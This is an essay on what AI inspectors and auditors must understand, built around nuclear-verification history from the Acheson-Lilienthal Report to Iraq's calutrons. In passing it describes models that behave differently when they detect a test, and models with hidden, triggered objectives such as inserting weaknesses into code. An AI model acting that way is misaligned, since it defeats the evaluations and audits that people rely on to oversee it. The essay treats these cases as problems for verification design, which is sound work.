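# How Much Outside Inspectors Must Understand to Verify AI Development

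## What inspectors of a technology are asked to find

Verification of AI development means checking from outside whether a company or state that builds artificial intelligence follows the rules that bind it and keeps the promises it has made. Some of those rules are already law, others belong to voluntary accords, and the most ambitious are still proposals for treaties between states. Inspectors will usually know less about the technology than the developers they inspect. Whether that matters is an old question. In 1946, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, an American plan for controlling atomic energy, held that inspectors had to know as much as operators.

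If two states agree that neither will build an AI model with more than a set amount of computing power, an inspector may have to determine whether a data centre's operator has kept to the limit. She can count the specialised AI chips and confirm that the number matches the operator's list. If the chips are busy, the operator may tell her that they are answering customers' questions, which the agreement allows, but the racks and cables would look the same if the chips were building a forbidden model. Another inspector may have to check a company's promise to hold back any model that could give real help to someone making a biological weapon. A safety test score below the threshold shows that the company has kept its promise only if the test measures what the company claims it measures, and if the company tested the same model that it plans to sell.

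Both inspectors work for an overseer, which can be any outside body that checks a developer or a state, such as an inspectorate, regulator, auditor or testing organisation. The host is the company or state under inspection. Misuse is the host's use of a technology in breach of a rule or promise, either by building something forbidden or by using something permitted for a forbidden purpose. The inspectors may lack technical understanding, which is the knowledge needed to recognise what equipment, code or data is for and to judge whether the host's explanation fits.

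### How developers build and test a model

An AI model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called weights, which determine its output when someone gives it a question or an image. In a training run, a program sets these weights automatically. It feeds the model an enormous amount of text, has it predict the next fragment, measures the error, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Thousands of chips repeat this for weeks or months. The developer then trains the model further on worked examples and on scored attempts at tasks, so that it follows instructions and refuses some requests. The result is a file containing the weights. Running the model is called inference, and anyone with the file and enough chips can do it. The weights are unlabeled, and although researchers can trace some of what happens inside a model, nobody can yet read its weights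 the way an engineer reads a blueprint.

Compute, the computing power used to train or run a model, is much easier to quantify. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single step of arithmetic. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) estimate that the most powerful systems of that year took roughly 10^25 FLOP each to train. Ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would reach that total in thirty days, and a thousand would take three hundred. From a count of chips, an inspector can therefore work out the most compute a site could have used for training in a given time, but not whether the host trained anything.

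The developer tests the model before release, and often earlier. Testers set it tasks, such as answering biology questions, breaking into a practice network or responding to requests it should refuse, and score the results. They also try to persuade it to comply with requests it should refuse. The scores depend on how the testers phrase a task, which tools the model has and how many attempts it gets, so two honest teams can report different results for the same model.

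Meanwhile, the company's own staff may have used the model for months to write code or help with research. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a developer might run certain dangerous systems only internally, or offer them only to selected customers, in which case tests of its public products reveal little about those systems.

### Inspection, audit, evaluation and verification

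People use these four words loosely, but the differences between them affect how much the overseer has to know. Brundage and colleagues define verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. For example, an overseer might check a company's statement of how much compute it used in training by recalculating the figure from the chips' records. Evaluation is broader. It covers any measurement or description of a model, or of the organisation that runs it, and does not require a claim to check. For example, an outside team carries out an evaluation when it gives a model fifty hacking exercises and reports how many the model completes.

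In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, then gives assurance that the organisation's statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. For example, President Trump and technology executives signed a voluntary accord on AI safety in September 2026. Companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed under the accord to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety, Reuters reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

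The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep nuclear material out of weapons, defines inspection in its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) as a set of activities that its inspectors carry out to verify that such material remains in peaceful use or is otherwise adequately accounted for. Wasil and colleagues describe a similar scheme in which an inspector in a data centre catalogues the chips' identifiers and compares them with the declared inventory.

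An audit normally includes both verification and evaluation, and an inspection is one way to verify. Audits can vary in depth. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. At the highest level, the auditor could rule out serious deception, but Brundage and colleagues judge that neither of the top two levels is feasible yet.

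### A forbidden thing, a forbidden use, an unnamed danger

How much an inspector must understand depends first on what she is there to find. The least demanding task is finding an object whose existence breaks the rules, such as a data centre above the permitted size or a banned type of chip. She has to recognise and count such objects, and an expert can put most of what she needs to know into a manual. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that inspectors could start counting chips and installing security cameras in data centres immediately if states let them in.

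Finding a forbidden use is harder, because the object itself is lawful and is where it should be. The IAEA gives the example of a safeguarded reactor whose operator secretly inserts undeclared uranium, irradiates it, and removes it once it contains plutonium. An inspector who only confirmed that the reactor exists would miss this. The difficulty comes from dual use, meaning that the same equipment or work can serve both permitted and forbidden purposes. Exporters of nuclear goods keep a separate list of dual-use items. In AI, such a list would have to include nearly everything, since the chips that run a permitted model can, in large enough numbers, train a forbidden one. Scher and Thiergart therefore treat locating chips and determining how they are used as separate problems. They doubt that an outsider could tell one use from another by signs such as power consumption if a well-resourced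 state were trying to hide the difference.

The most demanding task is noticing a danger that no rule yet covers. Suppose a tester checking whether a model will help with weapons sees that its answers change whenever a question looks like part of a test. This isn't on her checklist. To stop and report it, she has to know how the model would ordinarily behave and why the change could matter. Even knowing as much as the developer might not be enough, because the developer may have missed the danger too. Brundage and colleagues list the limits of developers' own understanding among the reasons for bringing in outsiders.

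The people who write the rules have some say over which of these tasks the inspector gets. Scher and Thiergart would ideally like states to restrict dangerous development itself, perhaps by requiring international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a given system is safe. They consider the field's understanding of AI safety too immature for that, so they use a limit on training compute as a proxy. An inspector can check whether a host stays under the limit, even though nobody can yet define the danger. But the limit may match the danger poorly, so a host can comply and still build something harmful.

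Inspectors verifying a pause in AI training would also need to understand more as the rules permit more activity. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey whose author disclaims expertise, argues that a treaty signed today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, because the technical tools are not ready. Inspectors at such a site would only need to establish that the machines are off. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, compares two less drastic arrangements: one lets chips run only permitted models, and the other lets training continue within agreed restrictions. She considers checks on training arguably more technically demanding. That seems right, because each activity a rule permits gives the host another innocent explanation for what inspectors find, and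 they have to be able to judge it.

### Declarations, and what hosts leave out of them

Most inspection systems begin with a declaration, the host's own statement of what it has and does. Inspectors can ask whether the declaration is correct, meaning that what the host declared is true, and whether it is complete, meaning that the host declared everything it should have. If an operator lists 10,000 chips and the inspector finds all 10,000, the declaration is correct, but it is still incomplete if the operator keeps another 5,000 in a different town.

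Nuclear safeguards used to concentrate on material at the sites that states had declared. After undeclared material and activities came to light at undeclared locations in some states that had accepted comprehensive safeguards, the IAEA began a programme in 1993 to strengthen its ability to verify that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. The programme led in 1997 to a model for additional agreements under which states report more and inspectors can see more. The agency offers credible assurance and says that absolute assurance is not possible.

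Establishing that a list is complete is hard, but not always because it requires technical understanding. An inspector looking for omissions has to search a whole country rather than just check the listed items, and a satellite image or a tip from a former employee may help her more than technical expertise would. If she finds 5,000 chips in another town, she needs to know only that they are AI chips and that the list omits them.

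### Missed violations and false alarms

An inspector can miss a host's violation or raise a false alarm, reporting a violation that did not happen. With the same evidence, an inspector who raises the alarm more readily will miss fewer violations but accuse more innocent hosts. The IAEA generally sets the chance of a false alarm in its nuclear accounting very low, for example at 1 per cent, to limit the number of spurious discrepancies its staff must investigate.

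The agency also splits the chance of detecting a violation into two parts: the chance that the inspector picks a falsified item to examine, and the chance that the examination shows it to be false. For the first part the IAEA uses a simple formula. If a host declares N items and has falsified D of them, and the inspector will tolerate a chance β of picking none of the false ones, she must examine about

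n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

items. With 1,000 items, ten of them false, and a tolerance of 10 per cent, that comes to 206. Her chance of detection is then 90 per cent, but only if she always knows a false item when she has one in front of her.

If each false item in her sample has an even chance of getting past her, her chance of detecting anything drops to about 66 per cent. Even this is too high, because it assumes that each miss is independent of the others. That assumption is reasonable for a noisy instrument, but an inspector who does not know the trick the host has used will miss it in every item. If half the inspectorate knows the trick and the host receives one inspector at random, the chance of detection is 45 per cent, and a larger sample cannot raise it above 50.

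Technical understanding affects the chance of detection through the recognition probability, which is the chance that an inspector who looks at a violation realises it is one. Extra visits and better access make her more likely to look in the right place, but they help much less if she would not recognise a violation there. An inspector who has never seen the technology in normal operation can also raise false alarms, because harmless oddities look suspicious to her.

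### Four kinds of misuse in AI development

In the data centre example, the violation is training beyond an agreed limit. If the host does this in a secret facility, the overseer can look for the facility, which is itself forbidden. In a declared facility, the chips are lawful and only the use is forbidden. A single visit there will rarely show whether the host has exceeded the limit, because the limit applies to a total that builds up over weeks or months and the inspector sees only one afternoon.

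A company that skips promised safety tests leaves a gap in its records rather than a suspicious object. An auditor with little technical knowledge can establish that a test report exists and has the right date. Scher and Thiergart add a check that the code and weights tested are the same as those in actual use. This is essentially a comparison of files, although doing it without exposing the host's secrets takes some engineering. A company can still run a weak test on the right model on the promised day, and recognizing that the test is weak requires someone who understands testing. Even an expert may have no firm standard to appeal to, since Scher and Thiergart describe the science of evaluations as still in its early stages.

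A company that doesn't disclose internal use publishes an incomplete list of the models it runs, omitting the one its own engineers rely on. Outside observers can't tell the engineers' work from customer traffic, but dozens or hundreds of people inside the company know about it. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for a wide range of claims. An interviewer who can't read code could still test whether the list is complete, as long as she knew which question to ask.

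The last kind is a model with an objective its users were not told about. It might favour its maker's products when it gives advice, or add a weakness to the software it writes for one particular customer. Such a model is an ordinary file of weights on ordinary chips, and it can give good answers until someone triggers the hidden behaviour. Under the September accord, according to The Standard's *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data center expansion*, independent auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. That wording covers an objective that arose during training without the developer's knowledge. But if the developer added the objective deliberately, the model works as intended, and an auditor who followed that wording exactly would have to pass it.

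## The 1946 argument that inspectors must know as much as operators

The claim that inspectors must know as much as operators goes back to a report written for the American government in early 1946, soon known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State, chaired a committee that had to work out what the United States should propose to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. The committee appointed five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that ran dams and power stations. The others were J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos; the president of a telephone company; and executives from Monsanto and General Electric. They toured the atomic plants, questioned scientists and geologists, and delivered the report after about seven weeks.

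In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected relying on inspection alone while states kept the dangerous work in their own hands. They had started from the popular idea of the time, which was to outlaw the bomb. Every state could go on mining uranium and building reactors, but it would promise not to make weapons and would admit international inspectors to check that it hadn't. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues still considered inspection a vital component of any controls.

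*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* says that effective control would require an organisation "as well and as thoroughly informed about the operations as are the operators themselves". This standard applies to the organisation, so not every inspector has to be a physicist. The standard varies within the report, which elsewhere calls for the organisation to be at least as inventive as anyone trying to evade it and expects the inspectors in its own plan to know far more than the people they inspect.

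### Five premises

The argument has five premises, about dual use, recognition, change, concealment and recruitment.

Atomic energy is dual use because of its physics. A state can get the explosive for an atomic bomb either by separating uranium-235, the rare light form of uranium, from the common heavy form, or by running a reactor that turns some of the heavy form into plutonium. Both products can also fuel power stations. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* therefore describes peaceful and military development as "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent", and an inspector who finds a working separation plant has learned little about its owner's intentions. But she may not need to know them if she can measure the uranium and plutonium and confirm that all of it is where the accounts list it, because then nobody has made a bomb out of it. Later chapters of the report concede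 that the overlap is incomplete. They would let states run small research reactors and use radioactive tracers in medicine, because neither could yield enough material for a weapon.

An inspector may walk past a violation without recognising it. Barnard and colleagues wrote that she cannot look intelligently for something "of whose principle of design and operation one has never heard". She might still notice its side effects. The separation plants at Oak Ridge were huge and used enormous amounts of electricity, and someone with no idea how they worked could have asked why a factory that produced so little needed so much power. Barnard and colleagues relied on such signs when they argued that a whole weapons programme, from the mine to the bomb, would be too vast to hide. They also warned that separation plants need not always be so large. A smaller method that used less power would remove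 these signs, and an inspector who knew only the signs would not know what else to look for.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* warns that even a well-trained inspectorate, if it does nothing but police a changing field, soon "will not know enough to be able to recognize new elements of danger". This seems hard to reconcile with another chapter, in which the consultants argued that existing knowledge was good enough for a system of control meant to last a decade or two. They expected more discoveries but thought a few facts would hold, above all that nobody could make atomic explosives without uranium. They were right about uranium, but they also thought that nobody could sustain nuclear fusion on earth for the foreseeable future, and by 1949 Oppenheimer was advising the government on whether to build a hydrogen bomb, which uses fusion. Yet a hydrogen bomb needs an ordinary atomic bomb to set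 it off, so inspectors who kept track of uranium and plutonium would have had a way to control hydrogen bombs too. An inspectorate's knowledge therefore becomes outdated faster when discoveries affect the facts its rules depend on.

An honest operator can explain a new process to a puzzled inspector, but the consultants expected a dishonest one to "conceal the discoveries by which he hopes to evade inspection". If so, expertise may not be enough, because an inspectorate with excellent researchers of its own may still not have made the discovery that the host is hiding. Knowing a technology is also different from knowing what a rival is doing with it. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a history for the US Congress, reports American officials' 1945 estimates of how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, guessed 20 years. The science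 advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant guessed three to four, and the Soviet Union took about four. All three men had access to the American secrets. An informant in the Soviet programme would probably have helped Groves more than knowing more physics.

Finally, the consultants wrote that policing and auditing "would not be attractive to the type of personnel essential for the job", and they feared it would draw the kind of man who had joined the Prohibition squads. The number of inspectors needed made recruitment even harder. They cited an estimate that one diffusion plant, which separates uranium by pumping it as a gas through porous barriers, would need 300 inspectors if a state ran it. The inspectors would check accounts and instruments, question employees of every rank, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working.

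Accountants and investigators can do much of that work, so an inspectorate of 300 would not need 300 nuclear physicists. The consultants' premise was a prediction about careers, and they had little evidence for it beyond the comparison with Prohibition. An inspectorate can make the prediction less likely to come true by paying well, borrowing staff or having specialists train generalists.

### Which premises concern knowledge and which concern rivalry

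The consultants described their reasons for rejecting inspection alone as "not merely technical" but primarily political, social and organisational. Wu sorts the arguments in a similar way. She classes dual use, the need for expert staff and the pace of change as technological, and recruitment, the friction foreign inspectors would cause and suspicion between states as non-technological.

Only the premises about recognition and change are purely about knowledge. They would hold even if every host were honest, because an inspector can miss a danger that the operator has also missed. The premise about concealment depends on the host having a motive to cheat as well as on the inspector being easy to fool. Dual use is a fact about the technology, but it causes trouble mainly between rivals, since a country that trusts its neighbour doesn't have to investigate what the neighbour's reactor is for.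 Recruitment is an organisational problem that leaves inspectors without the knowledge they need.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* also treats rivalry as a cause of cheating. A state that suspects its neighbour of secretly building a bomb has a strong reason to start its own secret programme, even if the suspicion is false. Inspectors also cause resentment when they arrive in large numbers, with special privileges, to question a state's good faith. The report concludes that no degree of technical competence could cope with these pressures as long as states carried on the dangerous activities themselves.

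If so, inspectors who knew everything the operators knew would still have failed. The consultants thought inspection required such knowledge, but they never claimed that it was enough or that ignorance was the main problem with inspection. They listed knowing as much as the operators as one of several technical conditions, and they called it decisive that no organisation limited to inspecting could meet those conditions.

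Leo Szilard, one of the physicists behind the American bomb project, disagreed. He believed that an international inspection system could prevent states from making atomic bombs, according to *World War III Preview*, Time's review of a book by leading scientists.

### Two remedies

The consultants proposed giving the dangerous work to an international Atomic Development Authority. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the separation plants and the plutonium reactors, and license states and companies to do the rest.

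*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that the Authority also do its own research and development, including on atomic explosives, and send its scientists to national laboratories "in the dual role of research workers and inspectors". Its engineers would visit power reactors mainly to give advice, and would see whether anything was wrong while they were there. Building reactors would keep the Authority's staff up to date with the field, and the consultants expected the work to attract scientists whom policing would repel. The Authority could also plan its operations to make checking easier, for instance by leaving a uranium deposit in the ground because the accounts would be too hard to audit. Outside evaluators who work inside AI companies are a weaker version of the same idea, since they are close to the work but not in charge of it.

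This remedy creates a new body that somebody has to watch. The consultants wanted the Authority's plants spread around the world so that no state could gain an advantage over the others by seizing the plants on its territory. For routine oversight, they suggested that an organ of the United Nations supervise the Authority much as congressional committees and the Bureau of the Budget supervise American agencies. That organ would know less about the work than the Authority, just as members of Congress know less about dams than the engineers who build them. Although the consultants wanted overseers to know as much as operators, they did not see this gap as a serious difficulty, probably because the Authority, unlike a state, would have no rival to arm against.

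Their other remedy was to change the law. If states may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds a mine has to follow the ore through the refinery, the separation plant and the reactor to learn what the state does with it. Under the consultants' plan only the Authority could mine uranium, and anyone else's mine would be a violation whatever its purpose. "It is not the motive but the operation which is illegal", they wrote, and they called an unauthorised mine a "red light", meaning that inspectors would need no further evidence of a violation. The same rule applied to separation plants and to reactors that made plutonium.

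The inspector now has to find a forbidden thing instead of a forbidden use. She needs to know enough geology to tell a uranium mine from a copper mine, and she needs a list of the mines that belong to the Authority. Limits on training compute are similar, because they apply whatever the developer intends the model for. But such rules also forbid a great deal of harmless work. Barnard and colleagues estimated that if atomic power grew large, about half of it would have to remain an international monopoly.

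### Checking a rule and drawing it

Somebody still has to decide which operations to forbid. The consultants counted an activity as dangerous if it could solve one of three problems in making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing plutonium or uranium-235 in sufficient quality and quantity, and turning these into a weapon. They also counted it as dangerous if a subtle alteration to the installation would let it do so. To apply that test, a rule-maker has to know what alterations are possible.

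The consultants, for example, wanted power reactors under national control to have no provision for inserting uranium or thorium. An inspector could have enforced the ban on thorium without knowing the physics behind it, but whoever devised the ban had to know that thorium turns into a form of uranium that can undergo fission when it absorbs slow neutrons. Wu notes that the government still classified this fact in 1946.

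The consultants also thought states could safely run power reactors on denatured fuel, meaning uranium or plutonium mixed with another form of the same element that spoils it as an explosive. Readers took this as stronger protection than it was. On 9 April, twelve days after the report came out, the State Department published a clarification by twelve scientists from the bomb project, including Oppenheimer, in a press release headed *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. They explained that ordinary chemistry could not remove the additive but a smaller plant of the Oak Ridge type could. Building one and processing enough fuel for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years. They thought it unwise to count on even a year's delay without reasonable assurance that no such plant already existed. With some materials, denaturing would only make the bomb less effective.

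An inspector with a sample and the right instrument could tell whether fuel was denatured. Judging how much denaturing improved safety required some of the best physicists and chemists in the United States, and they said they would need more information to give precise estimates.

The rule-makers would also have needed to keep experts on after drawing the boundary between safe and dangerous work. Barnard and colleagues wrote that it "will not stay fixed", and they thought that an agency unable to re-examine it would deserve no confidence. One of their own assumptions, about geology rather than physics, failed within about a decade. They had expected control of the mines to be manageable because rich uranium ore seemed to occur in few places. By the 1950s uranium had turned out to be more abundant than people had believed, and Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a history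 in a Los Alamos journal, considers control of the mines unworkable from then on. An inspector trained in 1946 could still have recognised an unauthorised mine in 1956, but there would have been too many places to look.

The people who draw the line can rely on experts for some of the knowledge they need. The consultants counted themselves among the laymen, and were confident that other laymen could test their conclusions with appropriate help from experts. This seems reasonable for a committee that can deliberate for several weeks with scientists present, but an inspector in a plant has a few hours and can often ask only the host's engineers.

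### The Baruch Plan

President Truman appointed Bernard Baruch, who had advised two earlier presidents, to present an American proposal to the United Nations. His speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the Authority and both remedies. Baruch said the Authority's research would enable it "to comprehend, and therefore to detect, misuse of atomic energy", a phrase he took almost word for word from the consultants. He also told the delegates that the Authority had to lead the world in atomic knowledge to be effective.

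Baruch added demands for swift punishment of violators and for the five permanent members of the Security Council to give up their veto in such cases. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working. The Soviet Union replied five days later with a plan that put disarmament first and international control afterwards, so each government was asking the other to take the first risk. According to Summerscales, the Soviet government also objected to Western inspectors on its territory, and it was already working secretly on a bomb. The Department of Energy's *International Control*, an official American history, describes Baruch's plan as a dead letter by early 1947. The talks continued until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested its own device.

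Knowledge played a part in the dispute because governments were afraid to give it away. An international agency cannot learn how to make atomic explosives without its members learning too. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed just to discuss the plan might save a capable state as much as a year out of five. Senators repeatedly asked Truman to assure them that the United States would release nothing before safeguards were in place. An inspectorate that knows as much as the operators can therefore spread the technology.

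In late June 1946, Doyle told Acheson that a State Department office thought inspection was probably not the "basic issue" at that point (*Memorandum by Mr. James E. Doyle, Assistant to the Counselor (Cohen)*, 1946). The office also thought the United States itself might not want to agree to unhampered inspection of its military establishments and factories. According to Summerscales's summary, *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the control efforts between 1944 and 1951, concludes that states put national security ahead of cooperation and that secrecy deepens mistrust.

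The failure of the Baruch Plan is consistent with what the consultants said about rivalry. It provides almost no evidence about whether inspectors have to know as much as operators, because no inspectors ever worked under the plan.

### What the IAEA has done with less

The world later adopted something close to the arrangement the consultants had advised against. States run their own reactors, many of them have promised not to build weapons, and the IAEA, founded in 1957, sends inspectors to check. The IAEA does not develop weapons or run power plants. If the consultants were right about change and recruitment, the agency should soon have fallen behind and been unable to hire competent inspectors.

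The IAEA has managed to inspect for decades, partly because it relies on outside expertise. In the mid-1960s the physicist Bob Keepin, who had worked at the IAEA, set up a programme at Los Alamos to develop instruments that measure nuclear material without damaging it. All IAEA inspectors now have to train there to use such instruments, according to Summerscales. He edits the laboratory's journal, so he has some reason to emphasise its contribution, but the arrangement is a good answer to the consultants because it shows that an inspectorate can draw on people who develop the technology without developing it itself.

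This weakens the consultants' first remedy more than their underlying claim. Los Alamos helped invent the technology, and it knows more about nuclear weapons than most of the states the agency inspects. Together, the inspectors and the laboratory that supports them may well know as much as the operators. An AI inspectorate could not easily copy this arrangement, because the people who know most about the leading models work for the companies it would inspect.

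The agency also benefits from a weaker form of the second remedy. A state under comprehensive safeguards may enrich uranium, but it must declare the material. If inspectors find undeclared uranium in an enrichment plant, the state has broken its agreement, and they don't have to prove whether it wanted fuel or bombs.

The IAEA, however, aims for less than the consultants demanded. They wanted security against surprise atomic attack, while the agency offers credible assurance about states that have accepted its inspections. Summerscales lists France, India and Pakistan among the countries that received peaceful nuclear help and later built weapons. India and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which other states gave up the right to nuclear weapons, so better-informed inspectors would not have stopped them. Iraq is a harder case for the agency because it hid an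 enrichment programme even though it had joined the treaty and accepted inspections.

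## What inspectors must know to recognise a violation

Iraq's secret programme enriched uranium with a machine that Americans had invented in the 1940s. Intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts all knew about such machines but didn't expect any country to use them. An inspector can therefore know a lot about a technology and still miss a violation.

An inspector may miss a violation because she doesn't know that the method exists. The consultants of 1946 worried about this when they wrote about recognition, but she can learn about the method by reading if somebody has published it. She may also know the method but not recognise its equipment, especially if it is half built or in a crate. Or she may see the equipment clearly but believe a false explanation of its purpose. To judge an explanation, she has to know how the innocent activity normally works. If the host says that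 a building is a transformer factory, an electrical engineer may be more useful to her than a nuclear physicist.

### Practising a field and conversing in it

Some of this knowledge is tacit. Tacit knowledge is what people learn by doing and can't fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle or how a machine sounds just before it fails.

Iraq's machine, the calutron, fires a beam of electrically charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field. The field bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 more sharply than that of the heavier, more common form, so collectors in the right places can catch the two separately. A writer in the Los Angeles Times (1991) thought learning to build one was not difficult, and had a 1958 book that described the equipment in technical detail. But some of the skill of running calutrons had never been published, and a new team would have to learn it by experience.

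John Googin, a chemist, joined the wartime calutron plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in 1944. According to Jasny's memorial tribute, *John M. Googin*, his first job there was to recover the large share of uranium-235 that did not end up in the product. Anyone who had done that job would expect to find a large chemical works beside a hall full of calutrons.

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, which is enough to practise a field, from interactional expertise, which is enough to discuss it but not to practise it. People acquire interactional expertise by talking with practitioners for a long time. Collins spent years among physicists who search for gravitational waves, and he can discuss their work fluently but could not build one of their detectors.

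Much of an inspector's work is asking questions and judging the answers, so interactional expertise should be enough for most of it. She can ask an engineer why a building needs its own substation and notice if the answer is odd. But that expertise helps less when the host has emptied the building and won't answer questions, because she then has only the walls and wiring to examine. Someone who has run such a plant can probably learn more from them.

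Another weakness of interactional expertise is that people who learn a field by talking to its practitioners also pick up their opinions. If the practitioners all think a method is obsolete, an inspector who learned from them will probably think so too.

### Why nobody looked for calutrons

In 1981, twelve years after Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Israel bombed Osirak, a reactor at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre. Iraqi officials later told inspectors that they had decided on a secret enrichment programme because of the bombing. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992) reports that work on calutrons began at Tuwaitha in 1982, alongside work on centrifuges and other methods. Jay Davis, an accelerator specialist, served on two of the inspection teams sent to Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, and David Kay led three.

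The United States had given up using calutrons to make bomb material soon after the Second World War because they were slow and expensive and used enormous amounts of electricity. These drawbacks mattered less to Iraq, which had large hydroelectric plants that stood idle much of the time. Iraq could also buy the necessary materials, machine tools and electronics without breaking export controls.

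Iraqi engineers started from unclassified American data and improved the old calutron design by adding microprocessors, fibre optics and computer-assisted manufacturing controls. These changes made the machines more reliable and cut the time between runs. Davis and Kay point out that experts had underestimated calutrons partly because they had not allowed for such improvements.

RMI's *Lessons from Iraq* (2017) offers a simpler explanation: American nuclear experts were thinking about how they would build a bomb themselves rather than how Iraq could. They wanted efficiency, while Iraq wanted something it could build without being noticed. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, intelligence agencies had also assumed that they would detect the technology early because it uses so much power. But a plant uses little power until most of its machines are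 running. Iraq's main plant was running only eight calutrons when the war began, in a hall designed for 70.

By the standard of 1946, the United States knew at least as much about calutrons as the Iraqi operators did. A Los Alamos report of 1982 had suggested that a country with plenty of cash, spare electricity and a large labour force might find them attractive, and Googin still worked at Oak Ridge. The United States still missed the programme because the people assessing Iraq had ruled the method out.

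In *Iraq's calutrons*, the physicist Gsponer (2001) says he concluded in 1979 that Iraq had chosen calutrons to enrich uranium, after Iraqi engineers repeatedly approached a colleague at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Several CERN scientists reacted angrily when a newspaper reported this in 1995, and the Nobel laureate Jack Steinberger called Gsponer's stories of military use of CERN pure invention. Iraqi officials also gave a later date than his, and he wrote his report only after the programme's discovery, so this is weak evidence that anyone could have known. But the first person to notice a secret project would plausibly be a specialist whom its engineers had asked for help.

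An AI inspectorate could make the same mistake as the intelligence agencies. Leading developers want to train models quickly, so they use large numbers of advanced chips close together. A host trying to evade a compute limit might accept a much slower training run on older chips at several sites. Inspectors recruited from leading developers might not look for this because they think it is too inefficient.

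### What inspectors and suppliers could see

Before the war, IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha twice a year. Thorne, who led one of the post-war teams, writes in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992) that the areas covered by the earlier inspections made up not much more than a quarter of the site. The inspectors did not check the other buildings because safeguards covered only declared material.

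Robert Gallucci (1998), an American diplomat who was deputy head of the UN commission for disarming Iraq, recalled that a calutron test stand was in the building next to a reactor that the IAEA inspected. An inspector with Googin's experience would have had no more right to enter that building than any other inspector. The agency could have asked for a special inspection, but it had never done so anywhere, and Davis and Kay found no record of any treaty member requesting one in Iraq or offering evidence to justify one.

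Iraq's foreign suppliers handled some of the equipment, but in a form that revealed little about its purpose. Each calutron needed an electromagnet that, when finished, was about 5.5 metres across and weighed more than 50 tons. Iraq's State Electric Establishment ordered the iron cores from a European foundry as crude castings, with specifications chosen to avoid suspicion, and Iraqi factories then machined them to their final shape. Someone who knew calutrons well might have recognised the finished part, but the foundry saw only rough castings ordered by an electricity company.

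Purchases for Iraq's centrifuge programme were easier to interpret. A metal-forming machine came with tooling for one application, and an electron-beam welder had a special feature to hold rotor tubes. UN inspectors wrote, in a report that Davis and Kay quote, that much of the equipment had several uses but that these fittings "remove most doubt as to the intended uses". Even an expert may therefore fail to recognise a violation if she sees the equipment at the wrong stage.

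### Reading the buildings at Tarmiya

After the war, the Security Council required Iraq to declare its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. The IAEA ran the nuclear inspections with the help of the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which also handled the other weapons. The agency's own inspectors mainly knew the civilian fuel cycle, so specialists in enrichment and weapons design, nominated by the five nuclear-weapon states, joined the teams.

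The first team arrived in May 1991 and visited Tarmiya, a large complex on the Tigris north of Baghdad. During the war, intelligence analysts had thought it might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. Iraq declared that the site made transformers. The Iraqis had stripped the buildings, but Thorne reports that the inspectors noticed the site's huge electrical load and its many identical distribution cabinets, which did not fit the declared use. To notice the mismatch, they only had to know roughly how much electricity a transformer factory needs.

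Identifying the site's purpose took more specialised knowledge. The main building measured about 80 by 120 metres and stood between two others that held well over a hundred one-megawatt transformers. The site had its own 175-megawatt substation. Davis and Kay write that the power supply and the layout pointed to calutrons. A smaller building had similar wiring, which suggested a final stage of enrichment. Others were laid out for chemical processing and had massive air filters. The inspectors could also rule out the wartime guesses about missiles and centrifuges.

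This makes the deduction look easier than it was. By the time Davis and Kay wrote their article, Iraq had admitted everything about the calutrons and given the inspectors drawings. According to Thorne, the first team went home with its questions about a secret programme unanswered. Experts who had worked on the American wartime calutrons studied the team's photographs of Tarmiya only after that, and by then there was intelligence that Iraq had been using the method.

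One of the experts was probably Googin. According to a profile published by Y-12, the Oak Ridge plant, he reviewed inspection data and photographs in 1991 and quickly identified places where Iraq was trying to build electromagnetic separation plants. Thorne describes photographs of buildings, and the profile says Googin identified locations. Neither supports the version people sometimes tell, in which a veteran recognised calutron parts in a photograph. The profile also says that missiles then destroyed all the sites Googin had identified, which can't be right for Tarmiya or its twin at Ash Sharqat, because aircraft had bombed both during the war. His contribution is credible, but the profile is a tribute to a celebrated employee and may exaggerate it.

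### A defector and a convoy

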